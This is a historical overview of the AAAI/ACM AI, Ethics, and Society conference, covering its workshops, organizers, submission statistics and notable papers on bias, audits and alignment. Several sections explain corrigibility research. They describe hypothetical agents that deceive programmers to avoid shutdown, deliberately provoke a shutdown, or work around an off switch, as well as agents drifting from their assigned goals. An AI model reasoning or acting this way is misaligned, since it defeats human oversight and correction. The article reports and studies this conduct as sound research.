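# The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES): history and role

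## From AAAI workshops to the first conference in New Orleans, 2015–2018

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic conference on the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence. Two scientific societies run it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a nonprofit founded in 1979 that also holds the large AI research conference of the same name. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, takes part through SIGAI, its special interest group on artificial intelligence. AIES first met in New Orleans in February 2018, and the 2025 meeting in Madrid was the eighth, according to AIES (2025). The program chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy, and AAAI wants papers that readers from all these fields can follow.

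The first AIES program, like the workshops before it, included researchers from both "AI ethics" and "AI safety." AI ethics researchers mainly study harms and injustices from systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, or decisions that nobody can appeal, while AI safety researchers mainly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control, including how to prevent catastrophe. Another main venue for AI ethics, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, originally FAT*), also began in 2018.

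### The AAAI workshops

By 2015 well-known scientists outside the field were warning publicly that AI might endanger the human race, and AI researchers disagreed about how their professional societies should respond. Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues collected short statements from eleven of these researchers in *Who Speaks for AI?* (2015). Michael Wooldridge of Oxford complained that the societies had stayed silent. Subbarao Kambhampati, AAAI's president-elect, disliked the "doomsday preoccupation" of the coverage and wanted colleagues to talk more about benefits. Tom Dietterich, then president, reported that AAAI had set up an ethics committee and thought the society should organize debates and workshops on contentious questions. Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired that committee, asked the big general AI conferences to provide a regular venue for discussing AI's ethical implications and social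 impact. Rossi and Kambhampati later sat on the first AIES steering committee.

AAAI had already held a one-day workshop on the subject in Austin, on 25 January 2015. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, edited the papers as *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2015). The workshop accepted *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), which gave AI safety one of its standard terms. Three of its four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) confirms the venue.

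Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They worry that an agent built to maximize a fixed utility function (a score for each outcome) has a reason to resist, since by its current score it does worse if someone stops it or changes the function. The obvious fix is to score normal work when nobody presses the shutdown button and shutting down when somebody does, but the agent then has a reason to steer toward whichever case scores higher. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the agent expects a press with probability one half. Its expected score is 6. If it can give up 1 point of normal work to deceive its programmers and cut the chance of a press to a tenth, its expected score rises to 8.3, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent gains by getting the button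 pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose.

Setting the two scores equal removes both incentives in this simple model. But the authors also wanted the agent to build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal, and they found no proposal that met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes earlier work as having no goals that were both corrigible and competitive. It offers a way to build a corrigible version of nearly any goal without losing performance.

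The second workshop met in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. The schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists two morning sessions on "AI and Ethics" and three afternoon sessions on "AI & Safety". The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and most of the afternoon speakers were researchers with FLI grants. FLI's own report of the day, Ariel Conn's *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (2016), calls it the "AI, Ethics, and Safety Workshop", but the published volume, which rankdblp lists with seven editors, has "Society" in the title. The sessions were not strictly divided by topic. A MIRI paper on limiting powerful optimizers was presented in the ethics morning, while Rossi and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke who also became a founder of AIES, spoke in the safety afternoon.

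Walsh's talk, on why the technological singularity may never happen, drew the most argument. According to Conn, Walsh held that even if machines improve themselves, the improvements need not compound, and intelligence could keep rising while approaching a limit. Several listeners objected. Max Tegmark of FLI pointed out that "it might not happen" and "it might happen" are compatible, and that this uncertainty is a reason to plan ahead.

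Two more of the Phoenix papers addressed long-term questions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to formalize convergent instrumental goals, which are sub-goals that help with almost any final goal, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on. Kaj Sotala asked how to define human values for a machine that has to learn them.

### Quantilizers

The MIRI paper in the morning ethics session was Jessica Taylor's on quantilizers, an example of the alignment work the workshops published. Taylor starts from an agent with an incomplete goal. Her example, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a program that has to make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't account for whether it crashes the market. An ordinary maximizer looks for the action with the highest expected score. When the goal omits something important, that action may be one no sensible person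 would take.

A quantilizer needs a goal and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the baseline's probability, and picks at random from that portion. With *q* = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

The safety guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. A quantilizer keeps a fraction *q* of the baseline's probability and rescales it to sum to one. This multiplies the chance of any surviving action by at most 1/*q* and reduces the chance of every other action to zero. So for any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. The guarantee is useful because it holds even for costs the designers forgot to write down.

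Suppose human traders crash the market once in 100,000 trades and each crash costs $1 billion, for an expected cost of $10,000 a trade. In the worst case for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, every market-crashing action ranks in the top tenth for profit. The quantilizer then crashes the market once in 10,000 trades, at an expected cost of $100,000 a trade. If crashing the market is the most profitable action, a maximizer does it every time, at a cost of $1 billion. Lowering *q* to 0.01 produces better trades on average but raises the worst-case expected cost to $1 million a trade. Taylor showed that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility among strategies with this kind of cost limit.

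An old objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer, since that is an excellent way to get a good-enough result. A quantilizer mostly avoids this problem if handing control to a maximizer is very rare in the baseline. Its more serious weaknesses are that its safety depends on the baseline and that the guarantee covers only one decision. At *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer can multiply a baseline risk by ten, which is reassuring only if that risk is small. Over two independent decisions the factor can reach 100, and over three, 1,000. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly.

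### San Francisco, 2017

Walsh chaired the third workshop, on 4 February 2017, and edited its papers, *AI, Ethics, and Society* (2017). According to AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, the program included an invited talk on AI for social good and papers on teaching ethics, formal models of moral theories, and safety standards. "The Off Switch", by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, returned to corrigibility. They proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that a human reaching for the switch gives it useful information.

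Soares and colleagues had argued in 2015 that uncertainty of this sort is not enough. They imagined an agent whose programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It is unsure how to do this, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. It doubts the facts, but not the programmers' rule for turning facts into a goal. Ryan Carey took up the dispute in a paper at the first AIES. The San Francisco workshop closed with a panel called "Value Alignment: what and how?", which included Conitzer and Russell. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on the values or intentions of the people it serves.

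### The founding of AIES

ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced AIES on 20 September, with submissions due at the end of October. In AIES's call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, the two societies cited growing public concern about value alignment, data handling and bias, regulation, and job losses. They wrote that only a "multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort" could find the best answers. Most of the call's twelve topics concern present systems (fairness, explanations, law, the workforce), but the list also includes "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI".

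Computer scientists treat a paper in a conference's proceedings, its published volume, as a finished publication. Many scholars in other fields need a journal article, and some journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. To accommodate both groups, AIES let authors choose to print only a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, so they could still submit the paper to a journal.

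Explaining the conference's origin in an interview with ACM (2019), Rossi said that computer science conferences usually serve one discipline and that no scientific conference let AI researchers, philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and economists present their work to each other. AAAI and ACM immediately backed the idea of creating one. She told ACM ByteCast (2024) that her interest in ethics began during a sabbatical year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, where she was the only computer scientist among about fifty fellows. She joined FLI's advisory board in the same year.

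Rossi did not mention the AAAI workshops in the 2019 interview, nor did the societies in the call, so it seems safest to treat the workshops as forerunners and not as the declared origin. Many of the same people were involved, though. Four of the six organizers of the San Francisco workshop joined the first AIES program committee. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists five steering committee members. Conitzer and Rossi had spoken in Phoenix, and Sven Koenig had co-edited the Phoenix volume. The other two were Kambhampati, for AAAI, and Bobby Schnabel of the University of Colorado Boulder.

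Each of four areas had its own program chair. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, oversaw AI and jobs. Gary Marchant of Arizona State University oversaw law, Huw Price of Cambridge oversaw philosophy, and Rossi, by then at IBM, oversaw AI.

The sponsors were just as mixed. They included IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University, the AI company DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit, FLI, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit whose stated mission is to improve civilization's long-term prospects for survival. Their money paid for students, speakers and social events and lowered the registration fee. The support from FLI and the Berkeley initiative shows that people worried about long-term risk wanted the conference to exist, but it is weak evidence of what the reviewers would accept.

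### New Orleans, February 2018

The meeting ran from 1 to 3 February, just before AAAI's main conference. (The online abstract of Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei's retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), has "February 13", evidently a misprint for "February 1–3".) The full retrospective, in SIGAI's newsletter *AI Matters*, reports that registration sold out, with over 300 people; Rossi later said more than 250 took part. According to AIES, there were 65 student applications for 20 places, though Kuipers and Mattei remember more than 70. Each successful student got free registration, a travel grant and a poster slot.

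The conference opened with an evening panel for the public at Tulane University, on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The panelists were Furman, the philosopher Paula Boddington, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the computer scientist Peter Stone. None of them came from a safety organization, although FLI had funded Boddington's work on codes of ethics for AI. The organizers described the evening in less dramatic terms than its title, promising discussion of bias, regulation and jobs as well as value alignment.

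The first invited talk, by Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT, presented the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the player chooses which of two groups of people will die. Three million people had made 40 million choices, and their answers differed between clusters of countries. The speakers stressed that they were describing people's attitudes, not deciding what cars should do. Kuipers and Mattei note that readers still take the results as recommendations, and that critics doubt whether answers about such artificial cases mean much.

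The other invited speakers came from fields further from AI. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union urged technologists to advise legislators on the use of AI in criminal justice. The economist Richard Freeman pointed out that fears of automation are old, and that inequality was rising before AI had much economic effect. The philosopher Patrick Lin said that good values alone cannot settle decisions that are neither right nor wrong, such as where in its lane a car should drive. Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk at MIT, asked developers to take moral responsibility for what they build.

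The organizers used an unusual format for the research papers. Four authors spoke for ten minutes each, then took questions together as a panel for twenty minutes. David Abel, a doctoral student at Brown University, writes in *AAAI 2018 Notes* that the panel in the governance session took several questions at once and each speaker chose which to answer, so he could not always tell which question an answer belonged to. One listener asked whether AI needed regulation now or only later. Wallach replied that standards for what companies may deploy were already needed.

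The meeting reminded Kuipers, a computer scientist who had helped organize the 2017 workshop, of his first international AI conference, in 1973. Both had inspired him, and the papers at both were "all over the place", often with little connection to each other.

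## Papers of the early years, 2018–2023

After New Orleans, AIES met in Honolulu (26–28 January 2019), New York (7–8 February 2020), online (19–21 May 2021), Oxford (1–3 August 2022) and Montreal (8–10 August 2023). The computer science bibliography dblp confirms the places in its list of editions, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES)*, but mistakenly gives Oxford the dates of the online meeting. The first three editions met beside AAAI's main winter conference; the preface to the Honolulu volume, reproduced in WorldCat's *AIES'19*, describes that edition as "co-located with AAAI-19". The pairing ended in 2021, when AIES moved to May.

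### The off switch

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed that a machine uncertain about what people want would have reason to let people switch it off. At the 2018 conference in New Orleans, Ryan Carey, with funding from MIRI, showed how this could fail.

The proposal belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person knows what she wants and a machine tries to serve her while learning her goal from her actions. Suppose the machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 20 or −10 to her. Acting at once is worth 5 on average. If the machine waits and lets her decide, she switches it off when the plan is bad (worth 0) and lets it continue when the plan is good (worth 20), so waiting is worth 10 on average. In general, if *u* is the unknown value of the plan, waiting is worth the average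 of max(*u*, 0), which is never lower than the average of *u* (the value of always acting) or 0 (the value of always shutting down). The machine therefore has no reason to disable the switch, since her reaching for it is useful evidence that the plan is bad.

This works only if the machine draws the right conclusion from the evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake in the formula that turns facts about the person into a score. In its example, the machine doesn't know one fact about her, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. A machine with the right formula takes the risky action only when she has signaled that θ is 0.

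Suppose that one machine in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be. A machine with this error scores the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she tells it. Learning more about her doesn't help, since evidence that θ is 1 raises the disastrous action's score. The wrong sign and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the machine's average value to her by 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other 95% of cases, the machine is worth about −1 to her on average, so she would do better without it.

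An off switch that the machine can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty machine values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54. A switch that it must obey does help, because she can begin by ordering the safe action and see whether the machine complies. A working machine does, for a value of 1. A faulty one starts the risky action, which reveals the fault in time for her to shut it down, for a value of 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

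But the faulty machine will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can find a way around them. Carey tried two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty machine shut down, but working machines then shut down too and accomplish nothing. The second repair, utility indifference, gives the machine a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected to get by continuing once it reached the switch. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, for example because the machine can use the switch's hardware for something else.

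Carey argued that making the machine unsure about its formula as well would not be enough, because no practical system can reason about every mistake its programmers might have made, and an off switch exists for cases where other precautions have failed. He also considered a safeguard by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the machine follows a person's orders for a trial period and keeps deferring to her if it predicted them badly. This safeguard would fail if the machine could not distinguish a good action from a bad one, because it would predict her orders perfectly, stop deferring, and then take the bad action indefinitely.

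Carey's example shows that the guarantee depends on the parts of the system most likely to contain mistakes. It doesn't show how common such errors would be, because he chose the numbers to make the failure vivid. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. He left open how to stop the machine from working around it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites his result when presenting corrigibility as a research direction.

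*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) described a limit that arises even without a programming error. Suppose a person's action is the single best one under goal A but tied with one other for best under goal B, and that she breaks ties at random. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the action raises the probability of A only to two-thirds, however rational she is.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, presented at the 2019 meeting, Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield examined why programmers leave things out. Economists have long known that no contract covers every circumstance. A worker paid by the box will still walk around a vase in the way because law and custom fill in what the contract omits, but a robot rewarded by the box has no such guidance. They proposed a research agenda, not a finished method, for machines that could fill such gaps as people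 do, by working out what the surrounding norms require. Carey's worry applies here too, since a machine's model of human norms is another component that could be wrong.

### Talk of an AI race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, shared the best paper award in New Orleans. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Cave held the same post at a sister center on the future of intelligence, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award*. The award is better evidence than the sponsors' money that the conference welcomed work on long-term risk.

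Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. Competitors in a real race have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and their rivalry can make conflict between states more likely. Calling AI development a race can lead to the same behavior. If a laboratory believes a rival won't wait, it has a reason to skip another six months of testing, even if that belief is false, and the rival then sees it hurrying. They asked AI researchers to consider their own part in this and looked for other ways to describe the work that would encourage cooperation.

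They thought the race was more than talk. Companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it aimed for global leadership. These pressures are also the main difficulty with their advice, because a change of vocabulary does little if competitors have good reasons to hurry apart from the rhetoric. Its effect depends on how much of the fear of losing comes from rhetoric, which is hard to measure.

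A 2019 commentary from the American think tank CNAS dismissed fears of a robot uprising but still concluded that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe systems, an argument that doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. At the 2019 AIES, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts presented a research agenda for modeling what they called the "AI bidding war".

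### Near-term and long-term

By 2020 many people sorted work on AI and society into "near-term" and "long-term". Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to this in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, presented in New York. They argued that the labels combine four separate matters: whether a researcher studies existing or far more capable systems, whether the effects come soon or last for a long time, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Someone who studies how today's recommendation algorithms might weaken democracy over several decades is studying present technology and distant consequences, so neither label fits. They proposed that researchers state where they stand on each of the four. This removes some false disagreements, though a real one remains about how much effort a small chance of enormous harm deserves.

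At the 2022 conference in Oxford, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen tried to connect AI that already exists directly to existential risk in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor, in their sense, makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle, but need not cause one itself. For instance, if recommendation systems spread false rumors during a severe pandemic, fewer people may follow the measures that would contain it.

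If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, someone who cares only about human extinction still has a reason to work on misinformation or concentrated corporate power. Their argument shows that these problems could contribute to extinction, but not by how much. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year. If today's AI raises that chance by a tenth, it adds 1 in 10,000. If the increase is only a thousandth, it adds 1 in a million, and other work would probably deserve priority. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggested estimating relative likelihoods as one way to extend their framework.

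### An audit of facial analysis

Most AIES papers dealt with systems already in use. In one of the most influential, presented at the 2019 meeting, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini studied whether publicly naming a company with a biased product leads the company to fix it.

The case was Gender Shades, an audit that Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published in February 2018. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on anyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies responsible: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' programs on the same photographs in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon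 and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7% and Kairos's was 6.6%, so a customer who looked only at these averages would have missed most of the problem.

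The contrast suggests that publicity worked, but the study's design can't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have been improving, and the named companies may already have been developing better versions. Those companies also knew which test they had failed, and a better score on those photographs need not mean equal improvement elsewhere. Still, the largest gains came where the audit had found the worst results, as one would expect if the companies were responding to it.

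Buolamwini (2019) cited both studies in written testimony to a US House committee in June 2019, and Raji and Buolamwini (2023) returned to the subject in *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, published in ACM's magazine. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft began withdrawing its gender classifier in 2022.

Amazon and IBM, along with Google and Facebook, sponsored the meeting at which Raji and Buolamwini presented these figures, according to the AIES program. There is no sign that this affected the paper. Two years later, though, AIES accepted the "Grey Hoodie Project" by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared large technology companies' dealings with academics to those of the tobacco industry. They were concerned, according to their abstract in AIES's *Poster session 5* (2021), because governments rely on academics for advice about AI and conflicts of interest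 can bias that advice.

An audit like this one treats bias as a defect that the manufacturer can repair. Melissa McCradden and colleagues questioned how much that approach can achieve in medicine. They note in their abstract, in AIES's *Paper session 1* (2020), that bias in medical algorithms often reflects inequality in society. So a hospital could equalize an algorithm's error rates without addressing the causes of its patients' unequal health.

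### Religious bias in GPT-3

Language models became a subject for AIES soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a completion as violent if it contained any word from a list that included "shooting", "bomb" and "kill". By this measure, 66% of the completions were violent, compared with about 15% when "Christians" replaced "Muslims".

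The word list was crude. One sample continuation in the appendix describes men robbing a bank at gunpoint and contains no words from the list, while another would count as violent because the men order "shots of vodka". But the researchers used the same list for every religion, and such mistakes are unlikely to produce so large a gap.

They also looked for the bias in other tasks. GPT-3 completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to…" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. The strongest comparable stereotype they reported for another group was "money" for "Jewish", at 5%. When they had GPT-3 write stories to go with photographs, a short caption that mentioned a headscarf could lead to a violent story. The weapons and settings varied between continuations, so the model was not simply repeating a few memorized headlines.

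Adding a flattering sentence before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working", reduced the violence. The rate fell from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it turned the stories to restaurants and money. The researchers concluded that adding such sentences might not be a general solution.

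*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the test on later models. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to avoid biased and toxic text, produced few violent continuations and showed only a weak bias. When the researchers replaced the names of religions with common personal names associated with them, violent continuations became several times more frequent, and the bias against Muslims reappeared clearly. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt. All of these models are now obsolete, and the figures do not apply to current ones. The paper remains relevant to testing because it shows that a model can pass on the exact wording that made a problem famous and fail on a close variant.

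### How much of the work concerned long-term risk

The rough count below uses titles from dblp's *AIES 2018* and its pages for 2019 to 2022, and from the AIES program for 2023. It leaves out invited talks, panels and student abstracts. A paper counts if it is about aligning AI in general, much more capable future systems, or extreme future harm. A few titles are too vague to classify without some knowledge of the paper. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), for example, counts because Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from transformative AI.

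| Year | Papers | Long-term risk or alignment | Including borderline titles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57 | 2 | 3 | 3.5–5.3% |
| 2019 | 69 | 3 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 2020 | 71 | 4 | 5 | 5.6–7.0% |
| 2021 | 105 | 2 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 77 | 3 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 2023 | 67 | 1 | 2 | 1.5–3.0% |
| All | 446 | 15 | 18 | 3.4–4.0% |

One borderline case is Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's 2020 paper on whether publishing AI research does more to help people who misuse it or people who defend against misuse, a question that matters as much for present systems as for future ones. Titles can also be misleading, since a general paper on AI governance may have been written with advanced AI in mind, and a philosophical paper on alignment may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Reclassifying two papers would change a year's share by two to four percentage points, so the apparent peak in 2020 means little.

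The overall share is more certain. Even if the count missed half the relevant papers, such papers would make up less than a tenth of the total. The low share doesn't show that reviewers rejected such work, since nobody has published how many papers of this kind they received. They accepted one in 2021, Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast: Superintelligence, Corporate Capitalism and the End of Humanity*.

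## Growth and the present conference, 2024–2026

After Montreal, AIES moved to October and became much larger. It met in San Jose, California (21–23 October 2024), in Madrid (20–22 October 2025) and in Malmö, Sweden (12–14 October 2026). The Madrid meeting was its first in continental Europe.

### Submissions and acceptances

The Madrid program guide (AAAI, 2025) gives the number of papers submitted and accepted each year, and the size of the program committee that reviews them. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper counts.

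| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Rate | Program committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 37.7% | 44 |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 31.8% | 88 |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 33.6% | 80 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38.1% | 93 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 33.6% | 163 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 28.7% | 139 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32.1% | 219 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 31.8% | 690 |
| 2026 | – | at least 205 | – | – |

The minimum for 2026 comes from the article numbers in the *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), edited by Aylin Caliskan and three colleagues. The number of submissions that year does not seem to be public.

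Submissions tripled between 2023 and 2025, but the acceptance rate stayed near a third because the program chairs enlarged the program in proportion. If they had accepted only 68 papers, as in 2023, the 2025 rate would have been 9%. The 2025 conference rejected 510 of the 748 papers sent to reviewers, a record number of rejections, and the chairs rejected a few more without review. The general chairs, Kush Varshney of IBM Research and Theodore Lechterman of IE University in Madrid, called that year's selection the most competitive to date, although the acceptance rate was lower in 2023 and exactly the same in 2019 (7 papers in 22).

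Varshney and Lechterman took the growth as a sign that the ethics of AI is no longer a niche subject. They are probably right, but submissions to AI conferences in general also rose steeply in these years, and the table doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

The guide also gives two different paper counts for the first conference, 57 in the program chairs' welcome and 61 in the table. The most likely explanation is that authors withdrew a few papers after acceptance. The dblp bibliography lists 57 papers for 2018, and its counts for the next four years match the table's or are one or two lower.

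The program committee grew even faster than the submissions, from 139 people in 2023 to 690 in 2025. Assuming three reviews per paper, the average load fell from about eleven reviews per member in 2018 to five in 2023 and just over three in 2025. Lighter loads should allow more careful reviews. But at least 471 of the 690 members had not served the year before, and a philosopher and a computer scientist who are both new to AIES may have quite different ideas of what makes a good AIES paper. Nobody has published data on how often the reviewers agree.

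### Organizers, rules and money

Two general chairs organize each meeting, and a separate group of program chairs oversees paper selection. For Malmö, the general chairs were Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University, according to AAAI's *Organizing Committee* (2026). The program chairs were Caliskan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington; S. Matthew Liao, a philosopher at New York University; and Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue. Chairs can come from fields quite far from computing. Emanuelle Burton, a program chair for Madrid, has a doctorate in religion and literature and teaches ethics to computer science students in Chicago.

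The conference still carries both societies' names, but AAAI now mostly runs it. AAAI staff handle much of the organizing, and AAAI (2026) describes AIES on the registration page as one of its flagship conferences. ACM published the early proceedings. AAAI Press took over with the 2024 San Jose meeting, whose proceedings are the first AIES volume in AAAI's *Archives*. The three main issues for the Madrid meeting run to 2,944 pages. ACM still has a smaller role, and helped pay for the 2025 student program through SIGAI.

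For the 2026 meeting, AAAI (2026) set a submission deadline of 21 May and promised decisions on 16 July, which gave reviewers eight weeks. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. A paper may have at most ten two-column pages, not counting references. Authors may add one page on ethical considerations, possible harm from the research, or how their own background might shape the work.

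AIES still offers the non-archival option of 2018, which lets authors print only an abstract and save the full paper for a journal. Authors must guarantee that the link to the full text will work for at least two years, and the paper goes through the same review as any other. Philosophers and legal scholars most clearly need this option, because their careers depend mainly on journals and law reviews. A paper already under review at a journal can be submitted to AIES only this way. As a result, some of the work AIES accepts is missing from its published record. The 2026 *Proceedings* contain several two-page "extended abstracts", presumably for this reason, including one on a test of how well language models can help teach a second language.

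AAAI prohibits text generated by a language model unless the text is part of the experiment, such as chatbot answers being analyzed. Authors may use a model to edit or polish what they wrote themselves. This distinction is hard to enforce, because someone who gives a model two pages of rough notes and asks for better prose could plausibly describe this as either polishing or generation. Authors may not cite an AI system as a source or list one as a co-author, and they are responsible for every error. Penalties can include retraction, a letter to the author's employer, and exclusion from AAAI's meetings.

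AAAI requires at least one author of each paper to present it in person, which makes it harder for researchers who have small travel budgets or need a visa to take part. Doctoral students can apply for a program that includes free registration, a travel stipend, mentoring and a short talk (AAAI, *Call for Papers (Students)*, 2026).

Sponsors help pay for this. AAAI's *Sponsorship Opportunities* (2026) lists four levels, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the two highest include a table at the conference to promote the organization. In June 2026 the conference website (AAAI, 2026) listed two sponsors, Google at the $20,000 level and IBM at the $10,000 level. It did not list the Future of Life Institute or the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both of which had supported the first meeting.

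### Madrid, 2025

The Madrid conference had 238 papers and only three days, so most papers were presented as posters. The other 44 were given as talks, in eleven sessions of four. The program chairs insisted that neither format was more prestigious and that they had chosen the talks to make coherent sessions.

Several titles in AAAI's program state a result. Kyra Wilson and colleagues report that biased hiring recommendations from a language model change the decisions of the people who receive them. Letting a human make the final choice is a common safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks if the recommendation shifts that person's judgment. Mengchen Dong and colleagues, including Iyad Rahwan of the Moral Machine project, present experimental evidence that workers managed by AI tolerate lower pay without losing motivation. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues found that readers treat a message labeled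 as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

One session focused on people's relationships with chatbots and included a study of AI companions and loneliness. Canfer Akbulut and colleagues had already presented a paper on the risks of humanlike AI at the 2024 conference in San Jose (dblp, *AIES 2024*, 2024).

Papers on long-term risk remained rare. Judging by their titles, six papers in Madrid were clearly on the subject and four were borderline, a share of 2.5–4.2%. The same method gave 3.4–4.0% for 2018 to 2023. No title mentions extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. Five of the six clear cases are about alignment, and most of these concern how to fit systems to people who disagree. The sixth, a poster by Rauno Arike and colleagues, is closer to the work of AI safety laboratories. It reports tests for "goal drift", in which an AI agent working on a long task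 gradually departs from the goal it was given.

One discussion session had the title "Alignment with Whom?", and in it Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik spoke about problems of aggregation, which means combining many people's judgments into one. A standard example from voting theory shows why this is difficult. Suppose a chatbot gets a question about a dangerous drug dose, and it can answer plainly, answer with a warning, or refuse. Three people rank the options:

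- Ana prefers a plain answer, then a warning, then a refusal.
- Ben prefers a warning, then a refusal, then a plain answer.
- Carla dislikes half measures, so she prefers a refusal, then a plain answer, then a warning.

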